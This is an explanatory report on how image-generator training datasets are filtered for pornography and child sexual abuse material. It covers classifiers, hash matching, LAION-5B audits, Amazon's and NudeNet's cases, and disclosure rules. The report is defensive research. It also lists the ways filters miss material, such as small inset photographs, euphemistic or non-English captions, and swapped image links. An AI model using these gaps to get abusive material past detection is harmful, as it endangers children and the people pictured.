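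The same document describes OpenAI's classifier for "racy" images, meaning those with nudity or sexual content. It checks DALL·E 3's finished pictures, not the training data, but like DataComp's classifier, it uses a small model on top of CLIP. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training images automatically, according to whether a text filter had judged the user's prompt unsafe. Many of these labels were wrong, since an unsafe prompt can still lead to a harmless picture. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a commercial image detector from Microsoft, after checking 1,024 images by hand to set the detector's threshold.

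The classifier often missed pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI therefore took harmless pictures and pasted a racy image over a fifth of each one. To stop the classifier from simply learning to recognise pasted rectangles, it also made copies with a harmless image pasted in the same place. Training on these pictures helped, and so did scoring three different crops of each picture and using the highest score. On a test of 64 difficult images, the first version of the classifier caught one, and the final version caught 50.

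An explicit photograph may take up only one corner of a collage or screenshot on a web page. A training-data filter that reduces the whole picture to a single CLIP vector will probably miss some of these photographs. Nobody has measured how many by inserting explicit photographs into web images.

### Combining detectors, pictures and captions

Developers who use several detectors must decide what to do when the detectors disagree. *mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual collection of illustrated web documents, treated an image as explicit only if two detectors agreed. One had to give pornography and sexual cartoons a combined score above 0.8, and NudeNet had to find an exposed body part with a score above 0.5. If a single image met both conditions, the researchers dropped the whole document. They checked 1,000 of the removed images and found that 63.4% were explicit. They found no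 explicit images among 1,000 they had kept, although a sample of that size could easily miss them if they made up only one in a thousand.

Aubin and colleagues, by contrast, used three detectors and removed a picture if any one of them flagged it. Suppose each detector misses 10% of explicit pictures and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will then miss only one explicit picture in a thousand. However, they will also remove more harmless pictures. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of these, the three together may remove almost 6%. In practice the detectors' mistakes are partly related, because they are trained on similar pictures and have difficulty with the same ones, so together they miss more than one explicit picture in a thousand.

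For MONET, the three detectors removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of the pool. Before running them, Aubin and colleagues had dropped 1.29 million LAION pictures that were missing from Re-LAION, a later version of the dataset that LAION had revised for safety. Afterwards they took a small set of explicit pictures, searched for the 100 nearest neighbours in what remained, checked them by hand and found nothing harmful. But removing everything that any detector flags does not make a model safe. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this with four detectors in *No Safe Dose*, and 13.6% of the resulting model's test images were still unsafe.

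Most filters that check both picture and caption follow a rule similar to that of Gadre and colleagues, who discarded a pair if either the picture or the caption failed. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 checked only the pictures. Birhane and colleagues recommended checking both, as the Conceptual Captions team had done. Checking both helps with the breastfeeding photograph on the fetish site, because a text classifier can catch the photograph's caption.

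If the caption is a euphemism, the image and caption may each pass a separate check even though the pair should be removed. A model that takes both as one input is more likely to catch such a pair. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which presents a dataset of detailed captions, describes a similar approach. It started with datasets that others had filtered, checked them with several commercial services, and finally ran everything through Google's Gemini, which handles both images and text and has its own safeguards. Running a large model on every pair takes far more computation than scoring a vector, so this step tends to come last, when fewer pairs remain.

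### LAION's tags

LAION also scored its pictures for explicit content, but used the scores as tags and left removal to the people who downloaded the dataset. The tags in LAION-400M were CLIP's estimates of whether each picture was explicit, and Birhane and colleagues found them unreliable. LAION-5B came with scores from a dedicated classifier, so users could choose their own threshold.

Developers choose different thresholds. *Haste Makes Waste?* describes training on LAION-Pop, a smaller selection from LAION-5B, after removing every picture that a classifier scored at 0.2 or more. The researchers call this threshold conservative and say it kept over 90% of the pictures. Gadre and colleagues had considered 0.2 for a very similar classifier but chose 0.1. Two models "trained on LAION" may therefore have learned from different amounts of pornography, and readers cannot tell how much unless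 the developers report their thresholds.

Tagging explicit images instead of removing them lets a museum keep nudes in the data for a model that recognises paintings, and it helps people who build pornography detectors find examples. But anyone who ignores the tags trains on everything, and LAION's table still contains the addresses of pictures that its own classifier flagged as pornographic. Removing those rows makes the safer choice the default, though everyone then loses the harmless pictures among them.

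By 2024 the developers of Stable Diffusion were removing explicit images themselves. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes using explicit-image detectors to filter out sexual content before training, for the same reason OpenAI had given for DALL·E 2.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Technical reports now routinely mention a filter for explicit images, but seldom give it more than a sentence. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes seven stages of filtering. The first stage filters out explicit images, along with broken files, small pictures and duplicates. In the third, two CLIP-like models check whether pictures match their website captions. Alibaba shows examples of pictures that are too bright or too saturated, but does not give the explicit-content filter's threshold or the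 share of pictures it removed.

*HiDream-I1* (2025), the report on another image generator, is more specific about the filter, naming LAION's public classifier. LAION made the classifier to tag a research dataset, and other developers now use it to help clean their data. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on the generator's successor, also lists a ready-made explicit-image classifier, alongside models that look for watermarks and unattractive pictures.

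Some companies describe what they remove in more detail than how they remove it. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) states that the company filtered FLUX.2's pre-training data for "multiple categories of nude and pornographic material" and for known child sexual abuse material, which it identified with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit. One aim was to stop users from combining lawful elements into an unlawful picture. The company does not list the categories or say how much it removed. It reports that later training reduced the models' weaknesses by 77 to 98%, but it gives no such figure for filtering.

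Runway aims to exclude all sexual content, whether it shows adults or minors. McDowell lists three methods: hash matching (comparing pictures with known illegal images), child-safety classifiers, and moderation by a large language model. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation*, a disclosure of its training data, mentions "safety filtering" for data with a known risk of containing CSAM and for "other categories of sensitive or disallowed content". The latter phrase could mean all nudity or only the most extreme pornography.

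Companies publish less about filtering training data than about filtering in finished products, and the difference is especially clear at OpenAI. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives recall for the filters that check users' requests and the resulting pictures, but does not discuss filtering the training data. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules, the filters caught 96.1% of the pictures that broke them in the ordinary mode and 87.5% in the mode that reasons before drawing. September's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions safety classifiers for training data but gives no threshold, recall or share of data removed. OpenAI had published the share removed for DALL·E 2 in 2022.

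EU law has led companies to publish more documents about their training data, but not much more detail. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of this data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In the official template, companies describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, with blacklists, keywords and classifiers given as examples, but they can withhold trade secrets. Black Forest Labs wrote that it uses "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" for FLUX 3.

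*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. FLUX 3 received a B and a C, which is better than most image generators. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 got a C+ and a D+, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro a C and a D, and Midjourney a D and a D+. The grades cover the whole summary, so they are only a rough guide to what a company discloses about filtering. AIAL could not find summaries for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast, or for several versions of FLUX.2. Google has said it filtered for child-safety violations at several stages of preparing data for its Gemma models, but Gemma is a separate family from its image generators.

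The AI company Bria, which makes the image generator FIBO, relies on contracts more than on filters. According to a training summary published by Getty Images, Bria does not scrape the web and uses only commercially licensed pictures. Each supplier has to guarantee that its pictures contain no harmful material and do not infringe anyone's copyright. Bria can therefore hold the supplier responsible if an explicit picture turns up, while a developer who scrapes the web has no supplier to hold responsible. The supplier still has to check its pictures for explicit material, by eye or with the same kinds of classifier.

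## Do the filters catch what they are meant to catch?

When LAION released LAION-400M in 2021, it put up a page where anyone could search the pictures, and users soon complained that harmless words brought up pornography. Birhane and colleagues tested the version online on 12 September. They searched for "big" and "small", nationalities such as "Indian" and "Nigerian", and words for relatives such as "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). All of these searches returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some of the pictures showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of famous women.

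LAION's estimate that less than 1% of the dataset was explicit may still have been correct. One per cent of 414 million is about 4 million pictures, enough to fill the first page of results for many searches. The search page ranked pictures by how close their CLIP vectors were to the query's vector, so someone who typed "aunty" saw the few pictures that CLIP linked most strongly with the word. Those may look very different from a random sample of pictures of aunts. Birhane and colleagues accepted that the search tool might explain part of what they saw. LAION had tagged explicit pictures in this dataset but had not removed them, so their presence does not show that a filter failed.

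### Counting captions in LAION-400M

To avoid relying on the search tool, Birhane and colleagues downloaded the dataset's captions and web addresses. They took every caption that contained "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina" and counted how many also had one of their seven sexual terms in the caption or address. They then looked up how LAION had tagged the matching pictures.

| Word in caption | Matches | Also with a sexual term | Tagged "unlikely" to be explicit | Tagged "unsure" | Tagged explicit |
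|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

(In the published figures, the tags for "Nun" and "Latina" add up to two or three fewer than the totals.)

LAION described its tag as cautious, meaning that LAION preferred false alarms to misses. Yet the tag marked only 1.4% of the "Desi" items with sexual terms as explicit, and 79% as unlikely to be explicit.

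The crude word list inflates these shares, but it probably does not explain the differences between them. If the software counted the "hot" in "photo", all three shares would rise by about the same amount, so this error cannot explain why the share for "Desi" is twice the share for "Nun". Captions about hot curries might explain a little of that difference.

The figure of 164 is also a poor measure of what the tag missed, because the tag rated only the picture, and Birhane and colleagues kept finding harmless pictures with obscene captions. The tag is right to rate such pairs "unlikely". People looked at pictures in the searches but did not count them, and nobody checked how many of the 11,782 pictures were explicit, so the tag's recall is unknown. Still, nearly all of those pictures would have to be harmless for a tag that flags 1.4% of them to be reliable.

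LAION was similarly cautious about the classifier it built for its next dataset, LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that current automated filters are likely to pass harmful images and remove harmless ones, and they advised against relying on LAION-5B's tags to make a safe dataset for commercial products.

### What the filters left in CommonPool

CommonPool is a better test, because Gadre and colleagues had removed the pairs that their filters flagged. *Who's in and who's out?* looks at what remained. The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 of the pool's websites and had Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sort them by topic. The sites it could classify supplied about 400,000 image-caption pairs, of which 4,104 came from sites in a category that covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. A CLIP filter that keeps about 30% of the pool let 1,038 of these through.

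An image-caption pair from a pornography site may contain only the site's logo, so the researchers read the captions by hand. They found 211 that were sexually explicit, about one in twenty. Eleven of these also passed the CLIP filter.

The CLIP filter kept 25% of everything from these sites but only 5% of the explicit captions, although it was not designed to remove them. The most likely reason is that the image classifier ran first and removed most of the explicit pictures. Many of the remaining explicit captions were therefore paired with pictures that did not match them, and CLIP gave those pairs low scores.

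Scaled up to all 12.8 billion pairs, the researchers estimated, CommonPool contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million explicit captions, of which 250,000 to 450,000 would pass the CLIP filter. The second range rests on eleven captions and is too narrow. Chance alone makes something like 180,000 to 630,000 more realistic. Both estimates are also floors, since the researchers read only English captions from sites that Cloudflare had put in that one category. They did not open the pictures. (Five of the explicit captions contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl".)

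### Why a small error rate leaves millions of pictures

Suppose again that 3% of web pictures are explicit, the share LAION flagged in LAION-5B, and that a classifier is right 97.4% of the time about both explicit and harmless pictures. Suppose also that we run it on the 16.8 billion pictures that Gadre and colleagues downloaded.

There are then 504 million explicit pictures, of which the classifier catches 491 million and misses 13 million. It also removes 424 million harmless ones, so its precision is still about 54%. Filtering reduces the share of explicit pictures from one in 33 to roughly one in 1,200.

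The 3% is the shakiest of these assumptions. It is itself the output of a classifier, and LAION measured it on pairs that had already passed a CLIP filter. With the same accuracy and other shares, the results would be:

| Explicit share assumed | Explicit pictures missed | Harmless pictures removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 million | 432 million | 27% |
| 3% | 13 million | 424 million | 54% |
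| 10% | 44 million | 393 million | 81% |

The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error: missing explicit pictures and wrongly flagging harmless ones. If about half of the test images were explicit, as in the training data, a classifier could score 97.4% by missing 5.2% of explicit pictures and flagging no harmless ones, or by missing none and flagging 5.2% of harmless ones. On the 3% assumption, the first classifier would leave 26 million explicit pictures in the data, while the second would leave none but remove about 850 million harmless ones.

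The real filter was closer to the second kind. The classifier flags 5.4% of all pictures in the example, but it flagged 14.4% of Gadre and colleagues' sample at the threshold they chose. If 3% of the pictures really were explicit, it must have removed at least 1.9 billion harmless ones. It probably also missed fewer than 13 million explicit ones, though nobody has counted. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three common classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

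Whether 13 million is a lot depends on the material. A developer who only wants a model that seldom produces pornography may tolerate one explicit picture in 1,200. For images that are illegal to possess, a filter that catches 97.4%, or even 99.9%, is not good enough.

### Why filters miss material

Text filters are weakest outside English, a problem Gadre and colleagues noticed in their own caption filter. This matters because only about 40% of LAION-5B's captions are in English. Another 39% are in more than 100 other languages, and the software could not identify the language of the rest. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of a text dataset in 119 languages, also built from Common Crawl. In 11 of the languages, more than 10% of the text was pornographic, and in one set of paired English and Oromo sentences the share was 24%.

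Slang and innuendo are hard to filter in any language. An aubergine emoji means a vegetable on a recipe page and a penis on a dating site, but a classifier that receives only the caption has no information about which page it came from. Classifiers can also miss slang that appears after their training ends.

Even in English, filters are better at removing blatant sexual material than suggestive material. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) compares raw Common Crawl text with C4 and FineWeb, two filtered datasets used to train language models. Explicit pornography made up 78% of the toxic content in the raw text. In the filtered datasets the corresponding figure was 52%, and the sexual material was subtler, such as racy descriptions that sexualise people. These datasets contain web pages rather than captions, but a caption filter that looks for obscene words would presumably miss suggestive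 material too.

How well classifiers catch explicit pictures depends a lot on the setting. Most recognise a nude person alone in the frame, but may miss one standing in a group of clothed people. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* describes a test with 36,000 artificial explicit images in a wide range of contexts. Classifiers, including large general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images. The test was designed to find failures, so error rates on ordinary web pictures would probably be lower. Still, the results suggest that a 2.6% error rate on one test set may not hold elsewhere.

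Some harmful image-caption pairs get through because the filter checks only the image. It passes a harmless photograph with an abusive caption, and a model trained on the pair learns to match the two. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compares LAION's image scores with a separate rating of the captions and finds that filtering by image score alone leaves hateful text in the data.

A filter's result can become outdated because LAION and DataComp publish links to images. If a travel blogger stops paying for her domain and a pornography site buys it, her image links may lead to different pictures, while the dataset still lists the original captions and safety scores. Someone could also swap the pictures to corrupt models trained on them. DataComp's digital fingerprints guard against both problems if the person downloading the images checks them. LAION-5B's table has no image fingerprints, so its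 users would have to run the classifier again.

### Checking the pictures that were kept

People can measure a filter's precision by looking through what it removed. Recall is much harder to measure when the unwanted pictures are rare, because people have to find them among the pictures the filter kept. In the worked example, 13 million explicit pictures remained, but a person who checked 1,000 of the remaining pictures at random would have a 44% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, finding none in a random sample of *n* pictures gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 3/*n*. For 1,000 pictures that limit is 0.3%, or 48 million pictures in a pool of this size. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million is explicit, people would have to check 3 million pictures at random without finding one.

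Faces are common enough that a small sample can test a face detector. Gadre and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 3,293 random pictures. It found every clearly visible face in 90.5% of the pictures that had any, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial detector, so the blurring left at least one face recognisable in roughly one in ten of those pictures. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current methods also cannot remove all images of children from a dataset.

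Instead of sampling at random, researchers can search where explicit pictures are most likely to be. Aubin and colleagues did this for MONET by inspecting the pictures most similar to known explicit ones, as measured by DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions. DINOv2 was a sensible choice because many filters rely on CLIP, including LAION's classifier, which NVIDIA still offers to developers in a data-cleaning toolkit, according to its *NSFW Classifier* page. If CLIP gives some kind of explicit picture a vector like that of a harmless one, the filter will miss it, and a search with CLIP vectors may miss it for the same reason. Even if a search around a few starting pictures finds nothing explicit, there may still be explicit pictures in the dataset that are less similar to them.

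MONET's detectors removed 1.19 million pictures after LAION's safety revision, but that figure is weak evidence of how much the revision missed. An unknown number of those pictures were harmless, and some may have come from sources other than LAION.

The images used to build detectors need checking too. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to develop detectors of explicit content. The Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child abuse images or other harmful material.

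### Video

The team behind the largest open video dataset added no safety filters at the collection stage because the source platforms already moderate harmful content. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes 80 million videos totalling 13.5 million hours, plus 300 million still pictures taken from them and captioned by machine. About 97% of the videos come from YouTube and the rest from Dailymotion and Vimeo. The paper's main text reports no check for explicit material. People reviewed 134 clips, but only to see whether the captions were accurate.

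There is some reason to rely on the platforms, because they have moderators and receive complaints from viewers, while the makers of a dataset have neither. Broken links may also keep out some videos that broke the rules. Hochlehnert and colleagues could not download about 40% of the 130 million videos they tried, presumably including some that moderators had taken down since Common Crawl recorded the link. But a platform's rules cover what people may watch, and a developer may not want a model to learn from everything an adult may watch. Moderators also make mistakes. If they missed one video in 10,000, the dataset would contain about 8,000 that broke the platforms' own rules.

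Running an image classifier on one frame per second of video would mean checking 48.6 billion frames, nearly three times as many images as Gadre and colleagues downloaded. The average video lasts ten minutes, or 600 frames, so a classifier that wrongly flags 2.6% of harmless frames would flag about 16 in a harmless video of that length. Neighbouring frames look alike, so these mistakes would cluster in some videos and leave others with few or none. A developer who removed every video with even one flagged frame would still lose a large part of the dataset, while one who removed only videos with at least 20 flagged frames would keep some with short explicit scenes.

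## How child sexual abuse material gets into datasets and is removed

For most unwanted material, researchers can estimate how much a filter missed by looking at a sample of the images it kept. They cannot do this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing it is a crime in most countries and research is seldom a defence. Developers also cannot prompt a model for such images to test whether it has learned to make them.

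Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) gets into datasets by the same route as other web images, because crawling pages and matching captions to pictures work the same way whether or not a picture is legal.

*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that most organisations have no lawful access to examples, so they cannot train a good detector themselves, and that there is no public test set for comparing existing ones. Looking at the pictures can also cause lasting trauma. Developers therefore depend on a few organisations that handle the material, chiefly the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. These organisations give developers fingerprints of the pictures instead of the pictures.

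### Matching fingerprints

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file. One of the two main kinds, the exact (cryptographic) hash, changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. Different pictures almost never share an exact hash by accident, but a copy that someone has cropped, shrunk or saved again will no longer match the original.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. In a very simple version, software shrinks the blogger's photograph to a grid of 16 squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. The result might be 1111 1101 0010 0000. If someone saves a smaller copy, one square may drop just below the average, giving 1111 1100 0010 0000, which differs in one place. A photograph of a mountain lake might give 1110 1100 0110 0001, which differs from the original in four places.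 A rule that accepts up to two differences will match only the copy, but a rule that accepts up to four will also match the lake.

Real systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, use much longer codes. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that they can recognise a known picture after someone has resized or compressed it. But a developer also needs a list of fingerprints to compare with, and not every supplier of the software provides one.

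Even a small error rate can produce many false matches, because there are so many comparisons. Checking 5 billion pictures against 10 million fingerprints takes 50 quadrillion comparisons. If unrelated pictures match once in 50 billion comparisons, the software will report a million false matches.

Both kinds of hash find only pictures that someone has already reported and an analyst has added to a list. They miss new pictures of abuse, even when the content would be obvious to a person.

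### Classifiers for new pictures

To find new pictures, developers use classifiers, such as those offered by Thorn and Google, that estimate how likely an image is to be CSAM. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that until recently the makers of these tools published very little about how well the tools work.

OpenAI broke with this practice on 16 November 2026, when it released a classifier, free for vetted organisations, along with the *OpenAI CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

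OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images to find 100 illegal ones, the new one would flag 520 to find about the same number, and the share of flagged images that are illegal would rise from 10% to about 19%.

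Companies that tried the classifier early reported figures that are hard to compare because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a ban depends on the company's rules as well as on the picture.

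The model card also reports recall by race. The main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other groups, so the share it missed was two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test pictures resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They also note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's image database, probably perform differently. Other makers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

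None of these tests used training data, where CSAM is likely to be much rarer than among pictures that a company already finds suspicious. Suppose one picture in a million is illegal, and a classifier catches 85% of those and wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand. In a dataset of 5 billion, it would catch 4,250 illegal pictures and flag about 5 million harmless ones. A developer could delete every flagged picture and lose only 0.1% of the data. If the developer reported them all to the authorities, however, more than 99.9% of the reports would be wrong.

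### What Thiel found in LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, carried out the most detailed public search of a web dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) examined LAION-5B, the source of training data for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the work began in about September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had reported suspicious pictures in the dataset and could not get anyone to act.

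Thiel's team sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched and checked the pictures. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years, and the team had to choose which pictures to check.

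The researchers started with pictures that LAION's own classifier had rated as most likely to be explicit. When PhotoDNA reported a match, the Canadian Centre looked at the picture, ruled out false alarms and noted cases in which the person's age was unclear. The researchers then searched the dataset for pictures with vectors similar to those of the confirmed matches, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. False alarms had to be removed before this search because they would have led it to more unrelated pictures.

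Pictures without a PhotoDNA match went through Thorn's classifier, and the Canadian Centre reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Finally, the researchers compared a list of exact hashes from NCMEC with hashes that LAION had computed for its pictures in early 2023.

404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed pictures make up about one in 5.8 million of the pictures in the dataset. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Thiel's team checked only a selection of the pictures, some that they suspected were never confirmed, and about 30% of the links they tried no longer worked. Many of the pictures behind those dead links would have been online when developers downloaded the dataset to train their models.

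If the dead links had led to CSAM as often as the working ones, the full count would be 43% higher. Thiel expected illegal pictures to disappear from the web faster than others, which would make the undercount larger. In the interview, Thiel first suggested that the problem was 30 to 50% bigger than the study could measure, then gave a "gut feeling" of two to five times.

LAION tried to keep CSAM out with a list of keywords and a machine-learning filter. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, and that LAION could have removed every image already known to child-protection groups if it had worked with one of them while building the dataset. Hash lists would have caught these known images, which are the easiest to detect, but not new ones.

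### The cleaned version

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. When it announced a cleaned version, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, not from Stanford, which had known about the pictures for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

Many people had copies of the table, so if LAION had removed only the links to illegal pictures, anyone with a copy could have found those links by comparing it with the new table. To prevent this, LAION removed many millions of other links at the same time.

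To find the illegal ones, LAION compared its table with hashes and links from three sources:

| Source | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

LAION did not need to open any of the pictures. It also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

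Re-LAION-5B came out on 30 August 2024 in two versions, and users must apply for access to either. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million of the original links (1.1%) whose pictures had very high scores for explicit content and whose text contained suspicious words. The "research-safe" version leaves out 176 million (3%) and is meant to exclude most pornography.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to its partners, and argues that this refutes claims of many thousands. The evidence supports neither claim, because LAION compared exact hashes and so would have missed any known picture that someone had resized, as well as every picture that no analyst had catalogued. The total is also lower than the 3,226 instances that Thiel suspected, and LAION does not explain why Thiel's 3,114 hashes produced only 1,714 matches. Some of the unmatched hashes may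 have been false alarms, and the wider removal of explicit pictures probably accounts for others. LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links no longer work, but this matters more for people downloading the dataset today than for establishing what earlier models learned from.

Old copies are still a problem. LAION asked laboratories to switch to the new version or use it to clean what they had, as the makers of MONET later did with their LAION pictures. But it cannot make anyone do so or delete images that people have already downloaded. Cleaning the table also does not change the older models that people still use.

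### NudeNet and Amazon

Datasets used to build filtering tools can also contain CSAM. NudeNet, a dataset for building nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019 when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined it in 2025. The Centre found nearly 680 pictures of concern, including more than 120 of victims whom analysts had already identified or knew from other cases. It did not search for new CSAM, so this count is also a minimum.

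About one in every thousand pictures in NudeNet was of this kind, a rate some 2,500 times higher than LAION-5B's, based on LAION's 2,236 matches. The comparison is rough because the Centre also counted other harmful pictures of minors. NudeNet's sources included pornography sites, so the higher rate is not surprising. The host removed the pictures after the Centre sent a notice.

By then researchers had used or cited the dataset, or a classifier trained on it, in more than 250 academic works. The Centre looked at 50 of these and found that 13 used the pictures and 29 used the classifier. Most of the 29 teams that used the classifier probably never had an illegal picture on their computers, and may not have known what it was trained on.

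In the other large case, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected abuse material in its training data the previous year. Amazon had removed them before training but had not said where they came from, which could make it harder for the police to find victims. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called the volume "really an outlier".

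Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in April that human review had confirmed only 4,376 (0.4%) of the 1,098,047 items it flagged as suspected CSAM in 2025. It withdrew its reports of the rest. Amazon had compared pictures and videos from the public web with known CSAM, and had deliberately made its matching rule too broad.

This was a sensible way to clean training data, because Amazon scanned billions of items and a million mistaken deletions made little difference to it. But the method was poorly suited to reporting crimes. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, so its staff could not check them. NCMEC's staff learned about the false matches only in January 2026, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

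NCMEC's report form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from an AI-made picture to a picture in training data. Amazon accounted for about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025. None of Amazon's reports concerned an image made by AI, but newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images.

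The 4,376 confirmed items are better evidence than the million reports of what web data contains. But Amazon has not published the exact number of items it scanned, so nobody can calculate a rate to compare with LAION's. Like Thiel's count, the 4,376 figure leaves out abuse images that the search could not recognise.

### Whether removing illegal images is enough

An image generator might learn to make CSAM from abuse images in its training data, or by combining what it learns from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on all three kinds of image. Thorn's 2024 analysis for Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and campaigners, gives both routes as reasons why the model was so risky.

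Judging by the number of images, a model's ability to generate abuse material seems to come more from combining what it learns from other pictures than from training on abuse images. LAION flagged 3% of LAION-5B as explicit, or about 175 million pictures. That is roughly 170,000 for every abuse image that outside bodies confirmed, or about 35,000 if the true number of abuse images was five times higher. These counts don't settle the question, because generators sometimes memorise pictures that appear repeatedly in their training data, and a real abuse image shows directly what a model would otherwise have to piece together.

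Researchers cannot train one model with child sexual abuse material and another without it, then compare what the models can produce, because keeping the images and generating new ones are both illegal. They have to test harmless substitutes instead.

Ana-Maria Creţu and colleagues removed images of children from a model's training data and tested whether the model could still produce pictures of a child wearing glasses, which they used as a substitute for abuse material. Even when only a small percentage of the images of children remained, some ways of prompting the model produced a child with glasses after only a few more attempts than with unfiltered data. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works, concludes that developers should not expect much protection from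 this filtering alone.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from the few images a filter misses. It is weaker evidence that a model can combine ideas it learned separately, since some of the remaining children may have been wearing glasses. It also did not test the removal of pornography. Kale and colleagues cite research in which models needed a critical number of examples before they could combine two ideas, so a good enough filter might leave too few. They regard it as an open question whether incomplete filtering can ever guarantee that outcome for CSAM.

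In the meantime, Thorn's advice to keep pornography and pictures of children apart is the safest. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel argued that deleting a few thousand links from LAION-5B would not be enough, and suggested removing either explicit material or images of children altogether. A general image generator loses less by removing pornography, because users can do without it more easily than they can do without pictures of families, schools and birthday parties. A developer who wants to keep pornography would have to remove the images of children instead, and Creţu and colleagues found that detectors cannot fully do this.

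Known abuse images should be removed even if they add nothing to what a model can do, because they are illegal and harm the people in them each time someone sees them.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-made child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase may partly reflect how and where its analysts looked, and the count cannot show whether the models that made the images were trained on real CSAM.

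### The law on testing and scanning

In Britain, developers who tested whether a model could make CSAM risked prosecution for the images they produced. In November 2025 the government proposed to let "authorised testers" run such tests, as CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) reported. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, wrote that the proposed legal defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

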